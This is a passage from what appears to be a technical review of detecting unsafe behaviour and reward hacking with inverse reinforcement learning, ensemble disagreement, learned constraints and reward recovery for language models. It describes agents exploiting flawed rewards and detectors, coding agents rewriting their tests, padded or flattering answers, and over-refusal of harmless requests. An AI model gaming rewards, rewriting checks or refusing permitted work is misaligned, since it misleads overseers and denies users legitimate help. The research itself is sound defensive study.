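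| Task and fault | Jensen–Shannon, average | Hellinger, average | Hellinger, range | Best F1 | F1 if every policy is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merging, speed measured in too few places | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| Merging, speed instead of commuting time | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 | 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
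| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.632 |

Every detector had an AUC below 0.6 on at least one task, and none was best on every task. The F1 scores overstate performance, because seven of the ten policies in the top row were problematic and flagging all ten would have scored just as well. Small differences between detectors mean little because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

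These detectors compare behaviour and do not use the faulty reward. Pan and colleagues did not test a detector that uses it. In the merging task where the reward was average speed, such a detector would probably have done worse than guessing, because the policies that blocked the merge earned more of that reward.

Recent work on this problem mostly concerns language models trained on learned rewards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the imperfect reward as a mixture:

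$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Suppose the reward is $\alpha q + (1 - \alpha)s$, where $q$ is true quality, $s$ is something irrelevant that the training data happened to reward, and $\alpha$ is the share of the reward that reflects quality. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a good result with $q = 1$ and $s = 0$ gets 0.6, while a bad one with $q = 0$ and $s = 2$ gets 0.8. If such bad results are rare in the training data, the reward will look accurate there, but optimising it will make them common.

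Retraining the detector on the agent's new behaviour may not solve the problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that when an agent and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often end up with the same blind spots. Tien and colleagues tried a version of this retraining, adding comparisons that involved the latest policy's trajectories and updating the reward, 50 times in all. The learned reward still predicted the comparisons well, but the policy still performed badly. They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the states in the training data, but it exploited errors in the penalty and did even worse.

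The pattern of a detector's errors may matter more than their number. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared realistic monitors with artificial ones that made random errors, which an agent cannot learn to exploit. During training, artificial monitors with accuracies of 70 and 90 per cent prevented cheating at least as well as realistic monitors that were equally or more accurate.

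Another approach is to examine the reward model's internal representations instead of its score. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one policy to exploit a fixed reward model, and trains an auditor to recognise the exploits from those representations. While the main policy trains, the auditor suppresses the reward for suspicious answers. This could help a detector whose score is no longer reliable, but the auditor learns only from exploits that the first policy finds.

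More expert demonstrations would make the reward more accurate where the experts go, but training would still push the agent towards the remaining errors elsewhere. A detector with a separately learned reward has a better chance of catching this, because an agent that exploits one reward does not necessarily score well on another. The two rewards also need different information, because if both are learned from records that leave out the wet floor, the agent and the detector will both miss it.

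## Uncertainty and learned constraints as additional features

A single recovered reward does not show how well the demonstrations support it. If several rewards fit the same demonstrations, a detector can use *ensemble disagreement*, the spread in the values they assign to a step. A detector can also check each step against a *learned constraint*, a limit on behaviour that an engineer infers separately from the reward. Oh and Iyengar tested disagreement as an input to their detector. Researchers have mostly tested learned constraints, and other uses of reward uncertainty, by measuring how well an agent acts on them.

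### A distribution over rewards

Bayesian IRL gives every candidate reward $R$ a probability instead of picking the best one:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\, P(R)$$

The *prior* $P(R)$ is how plausible the reward $R$ is before anyone looks at the demonstrations $D$. The *likelihood* $P(D \mid R)$ is how probable the demonstrations would be if the expert acted on that reward. The *posterior* is the product of the two, scaled to add up to 1. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses the Boltzmann model as the likelihood, with action probabilities proportional to $\exp(c\,Q(s,a))$. The engineer sets $c$ higher for a more reliable expert.

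Suppose that $c = 1$ for the delivery robot's experts and that the prior on the weight for entering X is uniform between −10 and 10. With 5 of 100 trips through X, the posterior has a mean of −3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If no trip had gone through X, the mean would be −7.4 and the standard deviation 1.6. The wider spread is a useful sign that the records hardly determine the penalty, but its size depends on the prior. If the prior extended down to −20, 100 trips with none through X would give a mean of −12.5 and a standard deviation of 4.4.

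In larger problems, the usual algorithm takes a random walk through the possible weights. At each step it proposes a small change, finds the best policy under the new weights, and accepts or rejects the change according to how well the resulting reward explains the demonstrations. The weights it visits form a sample from the posterior. This is slow because every step requires solving a planning problem.

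### Ten heads on one network

Oh and Iyengar approximate the posterior by resampling. They draw several new data sets from the recorded trajectories, with replacement, so some trajectories appear more than once in a set and others not at all. They then fit a reward to each set, which shows how much the result depends on which trajectories were recorded. For the robot, one set might contain three trips through X and another eight, which would give weights of −3.48 and −2.44.

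Ten separate networks would take about ten times as much computing, so Oh and Iyengar train one network that branches into ten output heads, each with its own resampled data. The reward of a step is the average $\bar r$ over the heads, and the disagreement is their standard deviation:

$$\sigma_r(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\big(r_k(s,a) - \bar r(s,a)\big)^2}$$

Oh and Iyengar acknowledge that sharing most of the network makes the heads less diverse, so the disagreement may understate the real uncertainty.

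Resampling also works worst in places that no expert visited, which is where the exact posterior is widest. If none of the 100 trips went through X, no resampled set contains such a trip, and all ten heads learn from the same evidence about X. They may still disagree because they start from different random weights, but this isn't guaranteed.

Heads can also disagree when there is no uncertainty about behaviour. Suppose one head has learned the entry reward and another the exit reward. They predict the same trips, but the first gives entering X a reward of −2.94 and the second gives it 0. The disagreement is 1.47, and the average is the split reward, which never sets off an alarm at −2. Comparing the heads' soft advantages instead of their rewards would remove this kind of disagreement.

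### Withholding uncertain alarms

Oh and Iyengar's stricter rule raises an alarm only if the normality score is at most −2 and the disagreement is at most 1.5. They intended it to avoid false alarms where these are a serious problem. A strange state that scores −3 with a disagreement of 2 therefore raises no alarm.

The table compares this rule with the score alone. Each cell gives recall, precision and F1.

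| Test | Score alone | Score and disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| GeoLife, 5% anomalies | 0.810 / 0.158 / 0.264 | 0.810 / 0.178 / 0.292 |
| GeoLife, 10% anomalies | 0.850 / 0.314 / 0.458 | 0.840 / 0.353 / 0.495 |
| Porto taxis | 0.566 / 0.924 / 0.702 | 0.534 / 0.936 / 0.680 |

In the 10 per cent GeoLife test, the results for individual people imply that alarms fell from 273 to 242, with 30 fewer false alarms and one fewer correct one. That is a good trade for spotting somebody else's trips. On the taxi data, the rule was slightly more precise but missed more of the long trips.

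Some of the difference may be due to chance. For one person in the 5 per cent test, the figures work out to 49 alarms with the score alone and 51 with the extra condition. An extra condition can only remove alarms, so the two sets of results probably come from separate training runs.

The rule works poorly for safety because experts tend to avoid dangerous states, which leaves the heads with little data about them. Disagreement may therefore be highest where a missed alarm would do the most harm. The rule can also fail to raise an alarm when every head scores a step below the threshold. For example, if five heads score a step at −10 and the other five at −4, in the same units as the rewards, the disagreement is 3 and the rule raises no alarm, although all ten scores are well below the threshold of −2. Counting the heads that score below the threshold would avoid this mistake.

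The two thresholds are also in different units. Oh and Iyengar standardise the score but not the disagreement, so doubling every reward doubles the disagreement but leaves the score unchanged. A fixed limit of 1.5 therefore suppresses more alarms for people whose rewards vary widely.

### Treating disagreement as a warning

The opposite rule treats high disagreement as a reason to act. It can raise the alarm or call a human.

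| Normality score | Disagreement | Oh and Iyengar's rule | Opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.5 | Alarm | Alarm |
| −3 | 2 | Nothing | Alarm or human check |
| 0 | 2 | Nothing | Alarm or human check |
| 0 | 0.5 | Nothing | Nothing |

Oh and Iyengar mention passing uncertain cases to a human but did not test it. Their GeoLife results give a rough idea of the work involved. A human given the 31 alarms that disappeared would have found one real anomaly among them. Checking them would be worthwhile if missing an anomaly is worse than doing 31 checks, which is easily true of an injury but perhaps not of an unusual taxi ride. The human would also have to check trips with an ordinary score and high disagreement, and Oh and Iyengar do not report how many there were.

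Harmless changes would add to the workload. For example, a new loading bay would cause disagreement on every visit until somebody retrained the detector. A moving car cannot wait for an answer, so slowing down might be the sensible response to disagreement in that case.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a way for a robot to ask its demonstrator fewer questions. The robot asks where an answer should most reduce the plausible worst-case loss from its current policy, so it doesn't ask about an aisle it would never use, even if it is uncertain about that aisle. The robot uses this method to choose questions while it is learning, but a detector could similarly call a human only when the plausible rewards lead to different decisions about a step.

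### Errors that all the heads share

Suppose that all $K$ heads have the same error $b$, and that each also has an independent random error with variance $s^2$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{K}$$

Adding heads shrinks the second term but not the first. Disagreement between heads measures only $s$, so the heads can agree perfectly and still share a large error.

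A missing input causes this kind of error because all the heads receive the same inputs. If the delivery robot's records leave out the condition of the floor and the spill moves to aisle A, every head still assigns a reward of 0 to entering A. The disagreement is therefore also 0, and would be even with a thousand heads. Disagreement mainly helps when a wrong reward hides a danger in places the experts never went.

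Disagreement between an ensemble's heads can reveal uncertainty only if the heads learn different explanations of the demonstrations. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a driver who always stops for pedestrians walking dogs, in recordings that never show a dog alone. Four rewards fit these recordings equally well: one ignores dogs, one favours stopping for pedestrians with dogs, one for pedestrians or dogs, and one for any object, including a plastic bag. If an ensemble's heads included the second and third rewards, they would disagree about a lone dog, which could trigger a request for help. If every head learned the second, they would all agree that there was no need to stop.

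Mahmud and colleagues have a person check the reward instead. The person names a situation, such as a lone dog, and the system shows the reward and how much each feature contributed to it. If the explanation is wrong, the person chooses a better one from those given by other rewards that fit the data. This can correct an error that all the heads share, but only if someone thinks to check a situation where the error appears.

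### A stated reward as evidence

The same uncertainty arises when an engineer writes the reward by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted in the environments the engineer had in mind. If $\tilde w$ are the stated weights and $\tilde M$ is the training environment, the posterior over the true weights $w$ is

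$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of a robot that follows the stated reward in training, and $\beta$ is how good the engineer is at designing rewards. The denominator $\tilde Z(w)$ accounts for how well the robot would have done with other rewards the engineer could have stated. One approximation treats the stated reward as $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces and runs maximum entropy IRL on them.

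In a test from *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, but the robot then meets lava. The training map had no lava, so every lava weight would have produced the same behaviour there, and the posterior for that weight is as wide as the prior. The robot samples weights from the posterior and plans for the worst case among them. If the samples for lava are −8, 1 and 6, it uses −8 and goes round the lava. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path, because a small sample is more likely to contain a bad weight for each terrain than one set of weights that is bad for all of them.

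In a harder version, the robot received 50 sensor readings instead of terrain labels. It still avoided most of the lava when the reward used the readings directly. But it did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The reward model then had no information showing that the square was unfamiliar. A detector that takes its inputs from such a classifier would have the same problem.

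*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the resulting policy as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled weights. A detector could use that variance as a feature, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it only for planning. They also note that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones. A detector would raise a false alarm at the gold, though that is less harmful than driving into lava. A more serious limit is that the method works poorly if none of its candidate rewards is close to the true one.

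### Bounds on how bad a policy could be

Brown and Niekum use the posterior to judge a whole policy. For each sampled reward $R$, they calculate how much worse the policy $\pi$ is than the best one:

$$\text{loss}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

They scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, since doubling a reward would otherwise double the loss. They then sort the losses. With 100 samples, the 95th smallest estimates the value that the loss under the true reward has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Their bound uses the 99th instead, to be 95 per cent confident that sampling error has not made the estimate too low.

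Three simulated driving policies were compared using a single 100-step demonstration in which the driver avoided other cars and changed lanes at random. The rival bound assumes the worst possible reward and depends only on how often each feature occurs. A higher bound indicates a worse policy.

| Policy | Collisions | Bayesian bound | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
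| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The safe policy ranked worst under the feature-count bound because it spent an unusual amount of time in the right lane. The Bayesian bound ranked all three policies correctly. This suggests that a recovered reward can separate unsafe behaviour from behaviour that is only unusual, though one of the features recorded collisions directly, and real records may lack such a feature.

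The bound also depends on $c$. In a navigation task where the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time, setting $c = 50$ treated the mistakes as deliberate choices, and the bound often underestimated the true loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds.

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) extends the method to Atari games by learning from ranked demonstrations, which avoids solving a planning problem for every sampled reward. Brown and Niekum suggest the bounds may help detect reward hacking, where an agent exploits errors in its reward. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) describes a version that first trains a network to extract useful features from the screen. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) also uses reward uncertainty to train cautious policies.

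These bounds are the closest to a detection method among those tested, apart from anomaly detectors. But they score whole policies, and a policy that is safe on average can still take a fatal step, so they are better suited to checking a policy before deployment than to raising an alarm during a trip.

### Constraints separate from the reward

With a single reward, a large benefit can outweigh a danger. Gaurav (2025), in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, gives the example of a truck that can earn 5 by delivering to company A or 3 by delivering to company B, and then loses 1 on the way back. The load for A brings the truck's weight to 300 kg, above the 200 kg limit. If exceeding the limit only reduced the reward by 3, the truck would choose B, but it would switch to A if A paid 7. A separate constraint on weight would rule out A however much it paid.

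This works only if the constraint applies to every trip. Some methods learn an *expected* constraint, which limits the average cost over many trips, so safe trips can offset a dangerous one. For example, three trips with costs of 0, 0 and 9 satisfy an average limit of 3.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer forbidden states, actions or features from demonstrations when the reward is already known. For a set of forbidden steps $C$, the probability of the demonstrations is

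$$P(D \mid C) = \prod_{\zeta \in D} \frac{\exp R(\zeta)}{Z(C)}$$

if none of them contains a forbidden step, and 0 otherwise. $Z(C)$ sums $\exp R(\zeta)$ over the trajectories that remain allowed. The best constraint therefore rules out the trajectories that the reward makes most attractive, without ruling out any demonstration.

Suppose aisle X is a shortcut worth 2 more than aisle A, and aisle Y is a detour worth 5 less than A. Without constraints, the model predicts that 88 per cent of trips will go through X. If all 100 recorded trips went through A, forbidding X raises the probability of the records from about $10^{-92}$ to 0.51. Forbidding Y as well raises it only to 1, so the records give little evidence for that constraint.

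Scobee and Sastry look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data well, adding them one at a time and starting with the one that explains most. This causes fewer false alarms than forbidding everything the experts never did, which would always fit best but would also forbid many harmless actions. But if Y has a live cable across it, the method is likely to leave Y unrestricted, because the experts had no reason to go there even without the cable.

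The constraint also has to hold in every demonstration. The robot's actual records contain five trips through X, so Scobee and Sastry's method could not forbid X.

In one test, Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from people walking through an empty space and then inferred a new obstacle from how people walked later. This detects a change in the environment, which is close to anomaly detection, but it does not test whether a constraint can identify unsafe behaviour.

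### When a constraint is uncertain

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of forbidden steps with a neural network that gives each step a number $g(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed. The network does not need a list of states or a known transition model. If $g(\zeta)$ is the product of these numbers along a trajectory, the objective is

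$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[R(\zeta_i) + \log g(\zeta_i)\big] - \log \sum_{\zeta} \exp(R(\zeta))\, g(\zeta)$$

Training raises $g$ on the experts' steps and lowers it on steps that a reward-seeking policy takes but the experts do not. Another term penalises values of $g$ below 1, which favours fewer constraints. Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a lion on the shorter of two bridges. The simulator leaves out the lion, but an agent can still learn to avoid that bridge from the experts' detour.

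In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) criticise how this approach behaves when $g$ is near 0.5. In the objective, a step with $g = 0.5$ halves the weight of a trajectory, while an extra reward of 1 multiplies it by 2.72, so a reward can offset an uncertain constraint. Multiplying $g$ along the trajectory can also make the constraint too strict, since 100 steps at 0.99 give a product of only 0.37. A detector could avoid both problems by using the lowest $g$ in the trajectory and calling a human when it is near 0.5.

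Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method, SafeQIL, trains a discriminator to estimate whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations, rather than inferring a constraint. It penalises unfamiliar states and discourages the agent from valuing them above the most similar demonstrated state. As a detector input, the discriminator's estimate would measure familiarity, so blind reversing in a familiar part of the warehouse would look fine.

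SafeQIL was tested on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each. The table gives the average cost of safety violations per episode. VICRL estimates a distribution over constraints. The two figures for Anwar and colleagues' method come from different settings.

| Task | No constraint | Anwar and colleagues | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 49.2 | 62.6 / 42.8 | 63.0 | 34.2 |
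| Circling within boundaries | 392.2 | 177.9 / 34.1 | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 299.3 | 222.0 / 145.9 | 34.7 | 70.1 |
| Pushing an object | 245.4 | 203.1 / 178.8 | 55.8 | 57.2 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost in every task, but the human demonstrators had a cost of 0 throughout. It also received much less task reward than the unconstrained agent, and its average reward was negative in the last two tasks. These figures measure how an agent behaves, so they do not show how many violations a detector would catch.

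Other recent methods address the bias towards too few constraints. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe a 2024 method that lets the engineer choose a confidence level and searches for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. This aim would suit a detector better than finding the smallest set of constraints, although it would cause more false alarms.

When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations from 40 to as many as 320, nearly all the methods generally got worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's strategy changed between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. Adding new recordings to a detector's training data could make the detector worse for the same reason.

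## Recovering the objective of the monitored agent

The detectors described so far use a reward recovered from trusted experts and treat a low value as a warning. An auditor can also apply IRL to the suspect agent's own trajectories. The recovered reward then describes what the agent appears to be pursuing, and the warning is a high reward for something harmful. Suppose a new delivery robot takes the wet aisle X on 60 of 100 trips. The maximum entropy weight for entering X is then $\ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41$, compared with −2.94 for the experts.

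The positive weight is suspicious, but it does not explain the behaviour, since X may just be a shortcut. Someone must also decide which objectives are bad, because the data no longer contain a trusted standard. The auditor usually needs many trajectories from the agent, so this use of IRL is better suited to reviewing past behaviour than to raising an alarm during a trip.

### The preferences of intruders

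*Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shinde and Doshi, 2025) uses logs from compromised computers to infer the intruders' preferences. The method links related log entries into a graph, then matches parts of the graph to templates for typical actions, such as downloading a tool or deleting evidence, to produce a trajectory of the attack. Bayesian IRL then fits weights to six features: discoverability, attributability, sophistication, impact, evasion and duration.

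Shinde and Doshi tested reward recovery on six staged attacks, each 7 to 55 actions long, from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Nobody knows an intruder's true reward, so they compared the results of two IRL methods. The two methods' rankings of the six features had correlations of 0.77 to 0.94. The rankings also mostly matched a list of the features that each attack displayed.

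However, the features are closely tied to particular actions. Contacting a control server counts towards attributability, and downloading a tool counts towards discoverability. Both features ranked in the top group in all six attacks. It is more plausible that the intruders needed the server and the tools and accepted the risk than that they all wanted to be found and identified, as a literal reading implies. The list used for checking comes from the same actions, so it could not reveal this mistake, and counting the actions might have worked just as well.

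Shinde and Doshi hope that such preferences can help identify who is behind an attack, because preferences change less than tools do. But two of the six attacks gave the same grouping of features, and Shinde and Doshi did not test whether attacks by the same attackers produce similar weights.

### A single decision by a driver

In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) fit a separate *reward profile* to each decision, because an average over many trips can hide a brief lapse of judgement. Each profile has a constant and weights for five measures, which concern lane changes, the gap to the car ahead, high speed, low speed and collisions.

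To find the weights, they simulate what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. The more an outcome $\hat o_k$ resembles the actual outcome $o$, the higher the reward they assign to it. Linear regression then looks for weights $p$ such that

$$\mathbf{r}(\hat o_k) \cdot p \approx e^{-d(o,\,\hat o_k)}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ lists the measures and $d$ is the distance between the two outcomes. Suppose the gap to the car ahead is the only measure, scored from 0 to 1, and the driver chose a gap of 0.4. If simulated gaps of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 have target rewards of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, the fitted weight is −1, as if the driver wanted to be close to the car ahead. A driver who was looking at a phone would get the same weight. The method therefore describes a lapse as a preference, although a negative weight on the gap could be a useful alarm in either case.

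Howard and colleagues used their profiles to work out whether one car's action had caused another's, by simulating what the second driver would have done if the first had not acted. In 115 motorway scenes, the method's best F1 was 0.768 and its highest recall was 0.835. Only one variant of their earlier system had a higher F1. They did not test the profiles as alarms, and none of the scenes had labels for danger, so these results do not show whether a profile can identify dangerous driving.

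They suggest that when a measure is missing, the other weights may act as substitutes for it, which could explain why the method overlooked some links. No measure covered staying in the lane, for example, and in one scene the simulated cars left the road. The method still reported, probably correctly, a link between the two cars, but for a nonsensical reason.

### Language models and reward hacking

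Intruders and drivers have fairly predictable aims, so an engineer can list the relevant features in advance. Listing them is harder for a language model that can write about anything. Many developers train such models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

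The reward model only approximates what people want. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the reward model's score but lowers the quality that the developers care about. In their survey, Wang and colleagues give examples that range from needlessly long answers and flattery to coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. An auditor looking for such problems should try to recover the reward that the model was actually trained on, including its flaws.

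Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied IRL to two small language models that they had trained to avoid toxic text. They fitted a reward that scored the trained model's non-toxic answers above the original model's toxic ones. Using this reward to separate toxic from non-toxic text was 84 per cent accurate for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. As usual in IRL, the reward was not unique, and eight versions with similar accuracy gave the same texts very different scores.

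When the toxicity training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was only 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that such a result can reveal a failed training run, but it does not show what the model learned instead.

High accuracy does not guarantee that the recovered reward matches the true one. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, gave extra weight to pairs of answers that the recovered reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. This raised the AUC of maximum entropy IRL for recognising toxic text from 0.885 to 0.922. The paper's text says that this version also came closest to the true reward used in training, but its table shows the distance from that reward growing from 0.709 to 0.822.

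### Fitting a reward to the change

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, developed a method for detecting reward hacking. Its first stage recovers a reward using only answers from the model before and after RLHF. They assume that training makes high-reward answers exponentially more likely. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi_E$ the model after it, the probability of answer $\tau$ to prompt $x$ is

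$$\pi_E(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)\,\exp R(x,\tau)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives a short answer 80 per cent of the time and a padded one 20 per cent of the time, and the trained model gives each half of the time. The reward is then $\ln(0.5/0.8) = -0.47$ for the short answer and $\ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92$ for the padded one. The high reward for padding is the warning.

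For real answers, these probabilities are unknown if the auditor can only collect samples. Beigi and colleagues therefore train a network to pick out one answer $\tau^+$ from the trained model among $K$ answers $\tau_j^-$ from the original model, with $K = 4$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp R(x,\tau^+)}{\exp R(x,\tau^+) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp R(x,\tau_j^-)}$$

If all five answers have the same reward, the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. If the trained model's answer is padded and the original model's four answers are short, the rewards above give a probability of $2.5/(2.5 + 4 \times 0.625) = 0.5$ and the loss falls to 0.69. Beigi and colleagues call this *contrastive* IRL because the network learns by comparing the two models' answers.

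An auditor who can read both models' probabilities could calculate the reward directly, without IRL. The advantage of a separate reward network is that the auditor can examine its components. But the total rewards it gives are not comparable between prompts, because adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

To test how well the method recovers a reward, Beigi and colleagues trained a language model on each of five known reward models. The table compares the recovered and known rewards. Overlap is the share of answers in the top 10 per cent under one reward that are also in the top 10 per cent under the other.

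| Known reward model | Spearman correlation | Same choice between two answers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The introduction to *IR3* reports a correlation of at least 0.89 for all five rewards, but only one reaches it. The recovery is still good, and the overlap is especially encouraging because reward hacking produces answers with high scores. ArmoRM-8B, which combines several objectives, had the lowest correlation.

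### Splitting the reward into parts

A high total may come from a good answer or from padding, just as a large benefit in a driving reward can hide a danger. The table shows two invented answers.

| Part of the reward | Direct answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Restates the question | 0 | 0.8 |
| Adds unnecessary caveats | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The totals are identical, but the parts show that most of the second answer's reward comes from padding. A reward network does not come with such a list, so Beigi and colleagues have to find the parts. The last layer of their network calculates the reward as a weighted sum of its internal activations, $R = w \cdot h + b$. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that approximates $h$ as the sum of a few patterns $d_i$ from a large learned dictionary. If $f_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$ in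 an answer, the reward becomes

$$\hat R(x,\tau) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,\tau) + c, \qquad \omega_i = w \cdot d_i$$

Each term is the contribution of one pattern, or feature. The autoencoder's training also penalises errors in the reward, so that the approximation keeps what affects the score.

To find the features responsible for reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues need a set of answers that they already know to be hacked. Let $\bar H_i$ be the average contribution of feature $i$ in these answers, and let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of its contribution in a general sample. They mark the feature if

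$$\bar H_i > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > 2$$

This score resembles Oh and Iyengar's normality score, except that it applies to one part of the reward and a high value indicates a problem. For example, if restating the question contributes 0.9 on average in hacked answers, and its general mean is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, its score is 2.67 and the rule marks it. If solving the problem contributes 1.2 in hacked answers, and its general mean is 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is 0.2. The rule does not mark it, even though it contributes more to the reward than restating the question does.

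The rule can miss a hack that has become common. Suppose a feature contributes either a fixed amount or nothing, and is active in a share $q$ of the general sample. Even if it is active in every hacked answer, its score is only

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

The maximum score is 2 when $q$, the share of answers in the general sample that contain padding, is one fifth, and it is lower when $q$ is larger. If $q$ is one third, the score can be at most 1.41, so the rule will never mark padding. Taking the mean and standard deviation from the model before RLHF would reduce this problem.

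In a test on overlong answers, Beigi and colleagues marked 22 features. A language model summarised the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and the features fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. In a test on excessive caution, the 19 marked features concerned refusals, hedging and stock phrases about safety.

### Detecting hacked answers

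Each answer's hacking score is the sum of the marked features' contributions. The table compares the AUC of this score with the AUCs of the reward model's total score and of a simple rule for each kind of hacking, such as one based on answer length. In the synthetic test, Beigi and colleagues could compare the reward used in training with a separate measure of quality.

| Type of hacking | Total score | Simple rule | Marked features |
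|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The marked features did best in all three tests. The total score was better than guessing, as one would expect if hacked answers tend to have high rewards, but it was also high for many good answers.

However, the comparison favours the marked features, because Beigi and colleagues chose them using known examples of the same kind of hacking. They estimate that the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples, while the total score and the simple rules use none. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained directly on the same examples, but they do not report one. The results therefore do not show that recovering and splitting a reward is better than training on the labels directly.

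Some evidence suggests that the marked features contributed to the problem. When Beigi and colleagues retrained the model with a penalty on these features, its refusal rate fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent on harmless requests and stayed about the same on harmful ones (89.8 per cent before, 91.2 per cent after). A classifier trained on the labels would not by itself show which part of the reward to change.

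*IR3* scores whole answers instead of single steps. That is adequate for detecting padding, but a coding agent may change many files before it finishes a task, so a score for the finished work would come too late to prevent damage. Scoring each change separately would bring back the ambiguity of potential shaping.

### Uncertainty about the objective

An auditor also needs to know when to distrust a recovered reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) uses Bayesian IRL to estimate a range of rewards that could explain how training changed a language model. It divides the data into five rounds and updates the range after each one.

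One test was to detect outputs affected by irrelevant keywords that had been inserted into some prompts. The AUC was 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier, 0.63 to 0.71 for the average recovered reward, and 0.86 to 0.88 for the variance of the reward. The uncertainty in the reward was therefore more informative than its average value.

But the variance may mostly measure how unusual the text is. The reward is a weighted sum of text features $\phi_i$, and Bou and colleagues estimate a separate variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each weight, so the variance of the total is

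$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \phi_i^2$$

The variance rises when the features take extreme values, whether or not the text is harmful. In Bou and colleagues' data, it had a correlation of 0.989 with the distance from the training examples. An ordinary anomaly detector based on that distance might have found the keywords about as well, but this comparison did not include one.

They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing broken fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. This difference would not have shown up in ordinary accuracy, because a reward fitted in a single round chose correctly in 76 per cent of test pairs and the five-round version in 75 per cent.

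### Hacks that nobody expected

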